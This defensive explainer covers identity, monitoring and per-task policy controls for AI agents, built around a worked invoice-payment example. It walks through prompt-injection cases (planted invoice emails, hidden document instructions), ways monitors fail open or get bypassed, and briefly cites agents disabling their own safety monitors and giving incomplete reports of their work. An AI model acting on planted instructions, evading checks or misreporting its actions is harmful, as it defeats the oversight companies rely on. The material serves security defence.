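If no policy applies, Entra allows the request at step 5. Microsoft warns that a company without a policy blocking unapproved agents has no boundary on their access. A high risk rating doesn't block access either unless a policy uses it. Without such a policy, Entra would record the risk and keep issuing tokens. Microsoft advises companies to start a blocking policy in report-only mode, which shows its effect without enforcing it, so someone has to turn on enforcement later.

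Entra evaluates these policies when it issues or refreshes a token. In between, the agent can make any number of tool calls without another evaluation, although some resources can respond sooner to certain events, such as a disabled account. Conditional Access can keep an unapproved or apparently compromised agent away from the banking tool, but like any check made when a token is issued, it can't evaluate the payments an agent makes after getting access.

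### Access that agent policies do not cover

Policies aimed at agent identities do not cover delegated access, because the subject of a delegated token is the user. A company could block every unapproved agent and still have one reading a clerk's mail on the clerk's behalf. The company has to control that access through its policies for users. But according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, a network location rule in these policies applies to where the user signs in, not where the agent runs.

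The user accounts that belong to agents are easy to overlook because neither a policy for "all users" nor a policy for agent identities includes them. Even if a company has both policies, Entra allows every token request from these accounts by default. EntraDiff's record of changes shows that Microsoft reworded its documentation to make both this exclusion and the one for delegated access explicit. Microsoft has also added options to select individual accounts and require a managed device, whereas its earlier instructions offered only a block on all agents' user accounts together.

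An agent that uses an API key bypasses Conditional Access because it never requests a token from Entra. The invoice agent could easily do this if the bank issues its customers a key. The company could keep the key in a gateway, register the gateway in Entra, and have the agent request a token for the gateway. Conditional Access would then control which agents can reach the gateway. The gateway would still need its own rules for payments, and the agent must not have a copy of the key.

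### Narrowing a token at each delegation

Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how Entra limits a delegated access token to a particular resource. The clerk signs in to the agent's application and receives a token that is valid only there. The agent sends this token to Entra with a second token that proves which agent it is. Entra checks that the two belong together, then issues a third token that is valid only for the resource the agent has named.

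A token for one resource can still permit many actions. In Graeber's email test, the token allowed the agent to read, change and send mail, alter mailbox settings and read information about groups. The agent needed only one of those permissions to send the message.

OpenAI describes a narrower scheme, in which each user request creates a task token that records the permitted purpose and scope. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a specific resource and action. NIST points to two specifications that could support such schemes. Rich Authorization Requests allow more detailed permissions than the broad categories in traditional tokens. Transaction Tokens, still in development, would carry the authorisation along a chain of agents and help ensure that it narrows at each step. If the invoice agent asked a second agent to look up a supplier, the second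 agent would receive a token that let it read the supplier register but not make a payment.

In such a chain, each set of permissions is a subset of the one before:

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂

P₀ is the starting scope, P₁ is the scope of the invoice agent's token, and P₂ is the scope of the lookup agent's token. The formula guarantees that P₂ contains only permissions in P₀, but not that P₀ was sensible. If P₀ includes permission to change suppliers' bank details, that permission carries over until some step removes it, and the software making the exchange needs enough information about the task to identify the permission as unnecessary. An agent that has followed planted instructions may also use its original token to request a different narrow token for whatever the attacker wants. Unless the service issuing the tokens has its own record of the task, it can reject only requests for permissions outside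 P₀.

In another test, Graeber showed how much harm one badly chosen permission can do. The agent acted as itself, using a token with a single role that let it add credentials to blueprints. It added a secret to a production blueprint unrelated to its own. Anyone with that secret could then have signed in as any agent created from that blueprint. The token could not have been limited to fewer roles because it had only one, which the administrator should never have granted.

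Radiant Logic, which sells identity software, notes that agents also inherit any excess permissions held by the people they work for. It advises companies to reduce employees' permissions and remove shared accounts before they design delegation for agents.

### The state of NIST's guidance

NIST has not yet settled how to apply least privilege to agents. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper that consists mostly of questions. These include how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, whether policies can change as an agent's context changes, and how to treat data that becomes more sensitive when an agent combines it with other data.

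The proposed project would cover agents inside companies and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. It would draw on existing standards, including OAuth, which governs how systems issue and use access tokens, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. Booth and colleagues also want to track where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that policies can account for this. The NCCoE would build example systems from commercial products and base a practice guide on them.

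The comment period closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a talk on 10 November, reports over 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as planned. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), offers a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. The concept paper sets no requirements, so a supplier can't claim to comply with it, but a company can use it as a list of questions for a supplier.

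### The invoice agent's limit

Suppose the company runs the invoice agent under a service account (an account for a program) left over from older payment software. The clerk asks the agent to pay this morning's invoices. An administrator can list what the account permits, what the task needs and what the clerk may do, then find the overlap.

| Permission | Service account | Task | Clerk | Overlap |
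|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read other employees' mail | Yes | No | No | No |
| Delete invoice mail | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Look up suppliers and past payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pay registered suppliers | Any amount | Up to €5,000 each | Up to €10,000 each | Up to €5,000 each |
| Pay other accounts | Yes | No | No | No |
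| Mark an invoice as paid | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agent acts as itself with the service account's permissions, it has access to everything in the first column. Delegated access would limit it to the permissions that the account and the clerk share, which still include changing a supplier's bank details. An attacker could send an email instructing the agent to replace a registered supplier's account number with the attacker's and then pay a €3,900 invoice. The payment would still count as going to a registered supplier, and it would be under the cap.

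Access rules that take the task into account close this route, but Conditional Access has no condition for the task. The administrator can permanently remove permissions that are never needed to pay an invoice, starting with permission to change bank details. The clerk also wants mailbox summaries, which don't require access to the bank, so the company could create a second agent identity for them that can only read mail. The €5,000 cap belongs in the banking tool or the gateway, where it applies regardless of the agent's instructions.

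The last row of the table shows a missing permission. The agent needs to mark invoices as paid so that nobody pays them again, but the service account doesn't allow it. Narrowing can't add a permission, so an administrator has to grant this one.

With these changes and a daily allowance of €10,000 enforced by the bank, an attacker who completely controlled the agent could make it pay out no more than that amount each day. The money would go to suppliers the company already knows and could ask for a refund.

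## Where to observe an agent and what to record

The limits on the invoice agent cap the cost of a bad payment, but they don't stop a bad payment below the cap or show the company afterwards how it happened. To do either, the company needs software that observes the agent at work. Where it attaches that software determines which facts the software can use.

### Five places to attach a check

| Place | Facts available | Facts missing | Can it block? |
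|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software (the harness) | The user's request, the text the agent has read, each planned call and its result | Use of a stolen token elsewhere; what a tool does once it has the call | Yes, before a call, if the software lets a check connect |
| A gateway in front of the tools | The tool, arguments and result of every call that passes through it | The user's request, unless the harness forwards it; calls by other routes | Yes, before the tool receives the call |
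| The browser or network | Destinations, times and volumes; page contents in a managed browser | The contents of encrypted traffic, unless the company decrypts it; agents on a supplier's servers | Yes, by refusing a destination or an upload |
| The operating system | Programs started, files opened and connections made on one machine | The task; anything that happens in a cloud service | Yes, by stopping a program or refusing a file |
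| The application that holds the data | The record affected, its sensitivity, and requests by every route | The user's request; what the agent read elsewhere | Yes, before the change or disclosure |

The PocketOS deletion shows why the observation point matters. An operating-system monitor on the developer's machine could have recorded the agent opening the file that held the token, but it could not have detected that the file was unrelated to the task.

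Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such connections, so one gateway can inspect calls from several agents. Illumio, which sells software for dividing up company networks, describes a joint product in which a gateway from Netskope inspects MCP traffic and controls which tools an agent may use. Illumio's part limits which internal systems can connect to each other. Those limits would help if an agent bypassed the gateway, but they can't distinguish a €4,200 payment from a €42,000 one.

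Checks in the application apply however a request arrives. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a rule that stops Copilot from using emails from external domains in its answers. The rule was in public preview in July 2026, and general release is due in late January 2027. It would block the route EchoLeak used, but it would also prevent some useful answers, as described earlier.

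Zeltser and Sounil Yu surveyed over 300 security professionals and found that they most often secured AI with general-purpose security tools and processes, and least often with products made specifically for AI security (Zeltser, 2026, *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*). If those general tools are mostly network and operating-system monitors, they will most often lack information about the agent's task.

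### Copilot Studio's one-second check

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building company agents. Since a preview in September 2025, customers have been able to connect it to an outside checker. The checker can be Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or software the customers write themselves.

Microsoft's security researchers illustrate the check with an agent similar to the invoice agent. It processes every message sent to a finance mailbox, creates records of the invoices and emails a confirmation to the sender. An outsider sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the agent's internal documents for sensitive information and email it back.

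1. The message starts the agent, which chooses a document search as its next step.
2. Before the search runs, Copilot Studio sends the checker the planned action and its context.
3. The checker has one second to answer "allow" or "block", and can attach a reason.
4. If the answer is "allow", the search runs. If it is "block", the agent stops and Copilot Studio notifies the user. In this example Defender blocks the search, and the attempt appears in the agent's activity history and as an alert to the security team.

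According to Microsoft's setup page, the context in step 2 includes the user's latest prompt, recent chat history, the outputs of earlier tools, the proposed tool and its inputs, and the agent's reason for choosing it. It also includes identifiers for the agent, the user and the company. A checker therefore has most of the facts needed to compare an action with a task, more than a network monitor or the bank would have.

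The first announcement described Copilot Studio sending a plan before the agent begins to carry it out. Microsoft's later developer reference is clearer about the timing and specifies a request each time the agent intends to use a tool. Repeated checks matter because an agent revises its plan as it reads, and a check on the opening plan would miss anything a later email added.

The check applies only to agents that choose their own steps, and Copilot Studio skips it for "classic" agents. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the manual for one such checker, explains that Copilot Studio calls the checker before a tool runs and never after, and that the checker does not scan tool outputs. The interface also accepts only a decision on the whole tool call, so if a customer writes a rule to remove a bank account number from an outgoing email, the software reports the number and lets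 the email go out.

In another of Microsoft's examples, an insider plants instructions in a shared document, and the agent follows them and opens a confidential file that the insider can't read. Defender intervenes only when the agent tries to email the contents out. That is soon enough if the contents can leave only by email, but an agent that puts them in its reply to the user makes no further tool call, so this interface would not trigger another check. These examples explain the mechanism, but they include no figures for missed attacks or false alarms, so they don't show how well it works.

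### Defender's checks on an employee's computer

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects employees' computers, has a preview feature for agents that run on them. It relies on hooks, points where an agent's software pauses and passes data to another program. Microsoft lists three: when the user submits a prompt, before a tool call, and after the tool responds.

The third hook lets Defender check a tool's response before the agent acts on it, which CrowdStrike's product for Copilot Studio does not do. For example, if a coding agent opens a web page of documentation with hidden instructions to read a local password file and post its contents to an outside address, Defender can find those instructions before the agent follows them.

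An administrator chooses one of three modes. In block mode, Defender stops the action, notifies the user and sends an alert. In audit mode, it sends the alert but lets the action continue. The third mode turns inspection off. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode to see how accurate the detections are, so an attack during the trial would be recorded but would still succeed.

The feature does not watch the agent's process continuously, even though it belongs to a product for protecting computers. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the hook passes on the command that starts the script, but other software has to monitor what the script does next. The feature supports Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, but not Cursor, where the PocketOS agent ran. Support for Cursor might not have helped, because Defender scans for prompt injection and the PocketOS incident involved none.

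### When the checker fails

A checker can crash, lose its connection or answer too late. The system then either lets the action go ahead ("fails open") or blocks it ("fails closed").

Copilot Studio originally failed open. In the preview announcement, Microsoft wrote that if no response arrived within a second, the agent "assumes approval and continues". Administrators can now choose on the setup page between allowing the agent to respond, which is still the default, and "Block the query". However, a note further down that page and the developers' reference both still describe a late answer as approval. CrowdStrike's manual says the configured setting applies, which is probably right, but a company that relies on blocking should test it by making its checker wait two seconds before answering. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* provides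 a test prompt that always produces a block, but this only confirms that blocking works when the checker answers.

Small failure rates add up over a session. If a checker fails on one call in 1,000, independently each time, the share of 40-call sessions with at least one failure is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%

With blocking, about one session in 26 stops for no good reason. With allowing, the same sessions each contain an unchecked call.

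Whether it costs more to allow an unchecked action or to block it depends on the action. Suppose the checker would catch 80% of fraudulent payments, a fraudulent payment loses €4,000, and blocking an honest one costs €3 of the clerk's time. If p is the share of payments that are fraudulent, allowing an unchecked payment costs an average of 0.8 × €4,000 × p, or €3,200p. Blocking is cheaper when more than about one payment in 1,070 is fraudulent. These figures are invented, and a company with very little fraud might conclude from its own figures that it should fail open.

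That conclusion assumes that failures are unrelated to attacks. But an attacker may be able to cause a failure, for instance by sending an email too long for the checker to process within a second. In that case p would be far higher among unchecked calls, so blocking is the safer choice for payments.

Blocking can also cause errors when it interrupts a task halfway. If the checker fails after the invoice agent has paid a bill but before the agent marks it as paid, the next session may pay it again. A company's own gateway could fail open for reading mail, fail closed for payments, and hold the final bookkeeping step until the checker recovers. Copilot Studio applies its setting to an environment, a container for a group of agents, so the company would need separate agents in separate environments to treat reading and paying differently.

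### A record of one payment

The company needs a record of every decision the checker makes, clear enough for somebody to follow months later. The example below covers the €4,200 paper bill and assumes that the harness forwards the clerk's request to the gateway, which writes the record.

| Field | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:06 | The gateway's clock |
| Session and step | Session 58, step 9 | The harness's count |
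| Agent | Invoice agent, version 12 | The agent's token and the deployment record |
| User | The accounts clerk, through delegated access | The clerk's sign-in |
| Request | "Pay this morning's invoices" | The message as the harness stored it |
| Tool and arguments | Bank transfer, €4,200, account ending 3391, invoice 2081 | The call as the gateway received it |
| Source of the account number | An email from outside the company; the supplier register has the same number | The harness's record and the gateway's lookup |
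| Agent's reason | "Invoice 2081 is due and matches our order" | The agent's statement |
| Decision | Allowed under version 7 of the payment policy; the checker answered in 0.3 seconds | The gateway |
| Result | Transfer accepted, reference 66120 | The bank's reply |

Records need separate fields for the agent and the user. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of surveyed organisations could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. Graeber's test email shows how this happens, because the mail log listed it under Graeber's name.

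The last column separates what the system can verify from what the agent asserts. The agent's reason may help an investigator work out what went wrong, but a checker should not treat it as evidence. Microsoft's developer reference contains a good, perhaps unintended, example. A user asks an agent to email a customer, and the agent's stated reason is "User wants to notify customer". That is accurate, but the call also sends a blind copy to an address at evil.com. The blind copy appears in the call's inputs but not in the stated reason. The incomplete final reports that Jha and colleagues found are another reason not to rely on an agent's own account.

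A verified field can still contain an unverified claim. The gateway can verify that the agent supplied invoice number 2081, but it has to look up the order to confirm that the invoice matches it. Likewise, the harness can confirm that an email arrived and what it contained, but not that the sender is owed money.

The gateway should record each attempt before forwarding the call and the result afterwards. If the bank's interface times out, the log will show an attempt with no result, and the gateway can check the payment's status with the bank before the agent tries again. That would prevent the accidental repeated payment described earlier. A log kept only by a Copilot Studio checker would not be enough, because the checker receives each request before the tool runs. It receives the result only if the agent plans another call and Copilot Studio includes the earlier output. The company has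 to get the final result from elsewhere, such as the bank or the platform's own logs. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, reports that the Defender integration logs agents' outbound tool calls in Purview, Microsoft's compliance service.

### How many companies could produce such a record

Probably fewer than half of organisations can see and audit every action their AI agents take. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported in October on a survey in which only 49% said they could, while 70% said they let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

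Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that Illumio's survey covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets, but doesn't say how Illumio recruited them. Illumio sells products that limit what systems can reach, and its report argues for such limits. The 70% figure also means less than headlines suggest, because it includes companies that have handed over some decisions but still require sign-off for payments.

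If both figures cover the whole sample, between 21% (70% + 51% − 100%) and 51% of companies have both delegated decisions and lost track of them. In the same survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, so many respondents evidently have some view of their agents without a complete record. Nobody tested whether the 49% could reconstruct an agent's actions. Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*, reports a similar figure from a newer survey by Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor.

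### Missing and altered records

An organisation can fully log every agent it knows about and still miss an important one. In a Harris Poll of 300 senior decision-makers for WitnessAI's *2026 Enterprise AI Risk Survey* (2026), only 18% of respondents at organisations using or piloting agents said that security had inventoried and approved every agent. WitnessAI sells AI security and so benefits from a low figure, but the figure is plausible because employees can easily install agents.

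Alerts can also go missing while the check still works. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, Defender keeps blocking suspicious actions in Copilot Studio if a company has not connected its Microsoft 365 connector, but the alerts do not appear in the Defender portal. The security team could then miss repeated attacks.

The simplest test of coverage for the invoice agent is to compare the bank statement with the gateway's log each day. A payment with no matching record in the log bypassed the gateway, whether through a copied token, a forgotten API key or a person at a keyboard. The comparison can't stop that payment, but it doesn't depend on the agent, the harness or the gateway reporting accurately or being switched on.

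An agent, or someone who controls it, may also interfere with monitoring. AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports one such case. The intruder in Cloudflare's Salesforce account deleted an export job to hide the theft. Agents on an employee's computer run with that employee's privileges, so they can usually change any log or setting the employee can change. This is why Defender has tamper protection for its runtime setting. The invoice agent's log should sit on a separate system, where the gateway can add records but neither it nor the agent can edit or delete them.

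The company can make later changes detectable by linking the records. Each record rᵢ gets a fingerprint hᵢ, which a standard hash function H computes from the record and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Changing or removing a record changes the fingerprint at that point and every later one. An intruder who can rewrite the entire log could recompute all the fingerprints, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a place the intruder can't reach. Linking the records doesn't reveal events that the gateway never recorded, or false statements that it recorded accurately.

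### The privacy cost

Good records also contain other people's information. A supplier's invoice may include a sole trader's home address and bank details, and the clerk's mailbox may hold an email asking about sick pay that the agent opened while looking for bills.

Sending this material to an outside checker creates another copy of it. Microsoft warns in its preview announcement that customers can't customise what Copilot Studio shares, and that providers may store or process the data outside the customer's region. A company that doesn't want to share chat history therefore has to disconnect the checker. Companies should settle where and how long the provider will store the data before connecting the checker.

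A log of full prompts and documents would itself be worth stealing because, like Cloudflare's support cases, it would collect credentials that people had pasted in. Removing passwords and tokens before storage reduces the risk, although filters will miss some.

The company could keep the amounts, identifiers, decisions and results in the payment record for as long as its accounting rules require, and store only a reference to the email and a fingerprint of its text. An investigator could then confirm that the email in the mailbox is the one the agent read. But the fingerprint can't recover a deleted email, and an attacker would want to delete the planted instructions that caused a bad payment. One compromise is to keep, for a few months, encrypted copies of outside emails that led to a payment, which only investigators can open, and to store no text from the rest of the mailbox.

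## Checking each action against the user's task

The gateway in front of the bank may have both the clerk's request, "Pay this morning's invoices", and the agent's call to send €4,200 to a certain account. It needs a rule that connects the two to decide whether to allow the payment. A language model can write that rule when the request arrives, or it can judge each call directly. Either way, the system's security depends on what the model reads and how much it decides.

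### Writing a policy for one request

Conseca, the prototype by Tsai and Bagdasarian, produces a new policy for every request. In their example, a user called Alice asks an agent to find her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones.

1. Conseca collects trusted input: Alice's request, her username, the date and time, the email addresses on the system, the names of files and folders, and the tools' documentation. The developer decides what to trust.
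2. A language model reads this input along with some example policies and writes a policy. For each tool, the policy sets out whether the agent may call it, what the arguments must look like, and the reason.
3. The developer can have Alice approve the policy before the agent starts.
4. Each time the agent proposes a call, ordinary code compares it with the policy. Alice's agent may send an email if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address is at work.com and the subject contains "urgent". It may not delete anything.
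5. If the call meets the conditions, it runs. Otherwise the agent receives the policy's reason and can propose something else.

Conseca needs a language model only in step 2, which can take seconds. The check on each call doesn't need one.

This short policy is too loose about recipients and too strict about subject lines. The pattern for the recipient's address has no end marker, so it also matches an address such as eve@work.com.evil.example. The model's stated reason is that the recipient must be on the list of work users, but the pattern doesn't enforce this, so a reviewer who read only the reasons would miss the gap. The agent also can't answer an urgent email headed "Server down" unless it changes the subject line. In the 20-task test described earlier, Conseca also refused steps that a task did not strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and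 the agent then got stuck.

### Keeping outside text away from the policy writer

Conseca lets the agent read everything but gives the model that writes the policy in step 2 only trusted input. If that model could read the invoice mailbox, an attacker's email claiming that a supplier had changed banks could lead it to write a rule allowing payments to the new account, and the code would enforce that rule like any other.

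This separation also answers most of the objection that Conseca uses one language model to restrain another. The two models may share every weakness, but the model that writes the policy never reads the text of an email, so instructions planted there can't influence it. The code that runs afterwards doesn't follow instructions in text. The separation doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, because the model that writes the policy can misinterpret a request even when no attacker is involved.

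The separation causes a problem when the user's request depends on content the policy writer isn't allowed to read. If Alice asks the agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, the policy writer can't know which actions to allow. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe this as a fundamental limitation.

The prototype treats file names as trusted input, but outsiders choose the names of the attachments they send. If an agent saves an attachment under its original name, an instruction planted in that name could reach the policy writer at the next request.

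### A policy for the Acme invoice

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to "pay the Acme invoice". The policy writer receives the request and two facts from the company's own records: Acme's registered account ends in 7718, and Acme has one open order, for €1,850. It could write this policy:

```
for the request "Pay the Acme invoice":

  allow search_mail       if folder is "Invoices"
  allow read_mail         if folder is "Invoices"
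  allow look_up_supplier  if supplier is Acme
  allow pay               if account is Acme's registered account
                          and amount is at most €1,850
  refuse every other call
```

The gateway then checks each call the agent proposes:

| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay €1,850 to the account ending 7718 | Allowed | The account and amount meet both conditions |
| Pay €1,850 to the account ending 0264 | Refused | An email gave this account as Acme's new one, but the register doesn't list it |
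| Email the supplier list to an outside address | Refused | No rule allows the agent to send mail |

Small changes would make the policy too loose. If it accepted any supplier with "Acme" in its name, it would also allow payments to a fraudster who had registered as Acme Services. If it capped the payment at the company's general limit of €5,000 instead of the order value, it would allow an inflated invoice.

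The policy is also too tight. It would block payment of a legitimate invoice for €1,862 that included a delivery charge. More seriously, it has no rule that lets the agent mark the invoice as paid. It also would not stop a second payment, because it checks each call separately. Rules that refer to earlier calls, such as those Sapien generates, could block that payment.

### Updating a policy during the work

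Sometimes the request doesn't contain enough information for a complete policy. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a to-do email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Once the agent has read it, the policy has to allow more tools, but the email might also contain an attacker's instructions.

Progent's rules cover tool names and arguments, much like the Acme policy, and code refuses any call that no rule allows. After a tool call, a language model decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the tool's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. An SMT solver, which checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, then looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse.

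If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies the new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. For example, a policy might let the invoice agent pay any registered supplier. Once the agent has identified the supplier as Acme, an update limiting payments to Acme's account would take effect automatically. If a planted instruction led the model to add permission to send mail, the solver would detect the expansion. The company can have a person decide on each expansion, or it can automatically refuse or approve them all.

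Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful tools.

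These tests approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the 1.0% measures only how well the model writes policies. With updates switched off, the first policy reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so for short tasks a model that reads only the request can usually write an adequate policy. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which would keep the reviewer's work manageable, though less predictable tasks would probably need more expansions.

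### Single-use permissions from several sources

The Acme policy takes the supplier's name from the clerk and the account number from the register. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, turn this division into a general rule. Their system, IntentCap, issues short-lived permissions called leases, and only one source may fill each field of a lease:

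- The user's request supplies the goal, the chosen objects, the destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions supply the procedure.
- A tool's definition supplies the parameters it accepts and the scope of its credentials.
- Tool results and files supply observed values, such as the contents of a table.

A language model proposes the lease, and code checks each field against its source. In one example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named software repository. If hidden text in a PDF names a different repository, the code rejects the lease because the user's request doesn't contain that name. A lease also has a budget and an expiry, and can be limited to one use, which would stop the invoice agent from paying Acme twice.

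Zhou and Zhang make a related distinction between information that can inform a decision and information that can authorise one. The agent can learn from an invoice that €1,850 is due, but the invoice can't authorise the payment. The amount is awkward under IntentCap's strict division because the clerk didn't state it, so the agent has to get it from another source. The order record is a better source for it than the email.

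Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. When they treated all four sources as one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. This is good evidence that separating the sources matters. But a replay doesn't show how an agent would respond to a refusal, and the researchers left measuring delay and success against live attacks to future work.

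### Rules, judges and hybrids

A system can check a proposed call in three main ways. With fixed rules, code compares the call with written conditions, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer. But the conditions can use only facts that code can read, such as an amount or an address. With a judge model, a language model reads the request and the proposed call and decides whether to allow it. It can handle an instruction such as "don't reveal our prices", but its answers may vary and planted text may influence them. In a hybrid, a model answers narrow questions about the call, and code uses the answers to decide.

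*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) uses a hybrid check in which a model answers five questions: whether the user wants an action, whether the goal is clear, whether the action could cause irreversible harm or disclose private data, whether the tool serves the goal, and whether the arguments fit the request. The model picks each answer from a short list, and code applies the same ordered rules to every task.

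In their example, a user asks an agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, but the transaction history contains a planted instruction to send the money to Eve. If the agent tries to pay Eve, the model should classify the payment tool as serving the goal but the recipient as not fitting the request. The code then blocks the payment and returns the reason, and the agent can pay Bob instead.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) uses more detailed facts, including where an argument came from and whether an earlier approval is outstanding. Code computes the facts it can, and a model extracts those that require reading. Before deployment, another model drafts the rules from tool documentation, harmless runs and past attacks. A solver checks the rules against stated safety requirements, an administrator reviews them, and the system freezes them.

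The table gives results without and with each defence. AgentDyn is a harder extension of AgentDojo, with 60 open-ended tasks in which outside text may contain useful instructions.

| System | Benchmark and agent model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0.8% | 83.9% → 79.9% |
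| ActGov | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0.0% | 83.9% → 71.3% |
| Progent, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% → 1.4% | 72.9% → 24.3% |
| ActGov | AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% → 0.7% | 72.9% → 51.1% |
| MetaPermit | Both, Qwen3-235B | 26.5% → 0.0% | 62.4% → 50.1% |
| MetaPermit | Both, MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.9% → 0.1% | 62.8% → 53.9% |

All three systems stop nearly all the attacks but differ much more in how much useful work they prevent. Some newer models also resist most of these attacks on their own. With MiniMax-M2.7, MetaPermit prevents attacks in about 3% of cases and loses about 9% of tasks. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for an agent that pays suppliers but not for one that summarises mail.

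Task completion falls most on open-ended work. On AgentDyn's shopping tasks, MetaPermit cut completion with Qwen3-235B from 45.1% to 9.3%. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, the agent completed more tasks under Progent than under ActGov on AgentDojo but far fewer on AgentDyn, although a competitor's test may not show Progent at its best. ActGov also had an advantage, because its rules were developed on half of the same benchmark. The researchers split the benchmark by pairs of task and attack, so a task in the test half could also have helped to shape the rules. On AgentDyn without attacks, the agent completed 10.0% of tasks under rules developed on AgentDojo, compared with 60.0% under rules developed for AgentDyn. A company would therefore need examples of its own agent's work before it could use ActGov, and would have to revise the rules when that work changed.

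Hybrids don't remove the variation in a model's answers. Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 queries 20 times. MetaPermit gave the same verdict all 20 times for 42% of the queries, and a direct judge did so for 32%. MetaPermit was also safer than the direct judge and completed more tasks, but the judge's prompt was much shorter and lacked MetaPermit's warning that tool results may contain planted instructions, so some of the difference may come from the prompt and not from letting code decide. In a more direct test, the researchers gave MetaPermit 95 malicious calls and text designed to manipulate its answers. Some answers changed, but the system allowed none of the calls.

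MetaPermit also has to query a model for every new call. Conseca queries a model once per request, so it should add less delay in a long session.

### Conditions in real instructions

Developers often want rules that a simple list of permissions can't express. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files that software projects write for coding agents. In these files, 90% of projects had rules about order, such as not committing code before running the tests, and more than 40% had nested conditions, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official service. The paper doesn't give the number of projects. The percentages count projects with at least one such rule, so they don't show what share of all rules are conditional.

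*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares security rules in such files with the coding agent's built-in controls. An automatic classifier found a matching control for only 16.6% of the rules, and human checks indicated that this figure was too high. The classifier tended to count a match when a control could block the command but couldn't express the whole condition. For example, permission patterns can't enforce "never commit secrets" because they don't inspect content.

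FAVA combines a model with a solver. The model turns the task and its conditions into a graph of data and actions, and the solver checks the graph before each action with outside effects. FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 cases and blocked 98.9% of the actions it should have blocked, but it allowed only 57.7% of the harmless ones.

The results also vary greatly between the four sets of cases. On OpenAgentSafety, the largest, FAVA allowed 2 of 56 harmless actions and scored 84.4%, the same as a system that blocked everything. Nearly all the harmless actions it allowed were in two other sets, and in the larger of those the benchmark supplied the evidence about what had happened. A typical solver check takes less than a millisecond, but building the first graph took 18.9 seconds on average in one test. Most of the errors came from the model's interpretation of the task.

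### Claude Code's judge model

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. By default it used to ask the user before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge model that takes over most of these approvals.

Claude Code allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project without consulting the judge. The judge reviews most other calls, including shell commands and web requests, in up to two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the call, it reasons about the same material before making a final decision. When a call is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

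The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the judge to allow a bad action. It removes the tools' results because they could contain planted instructions. A separate scanner checks those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. Anthropic also tried giving the judge only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

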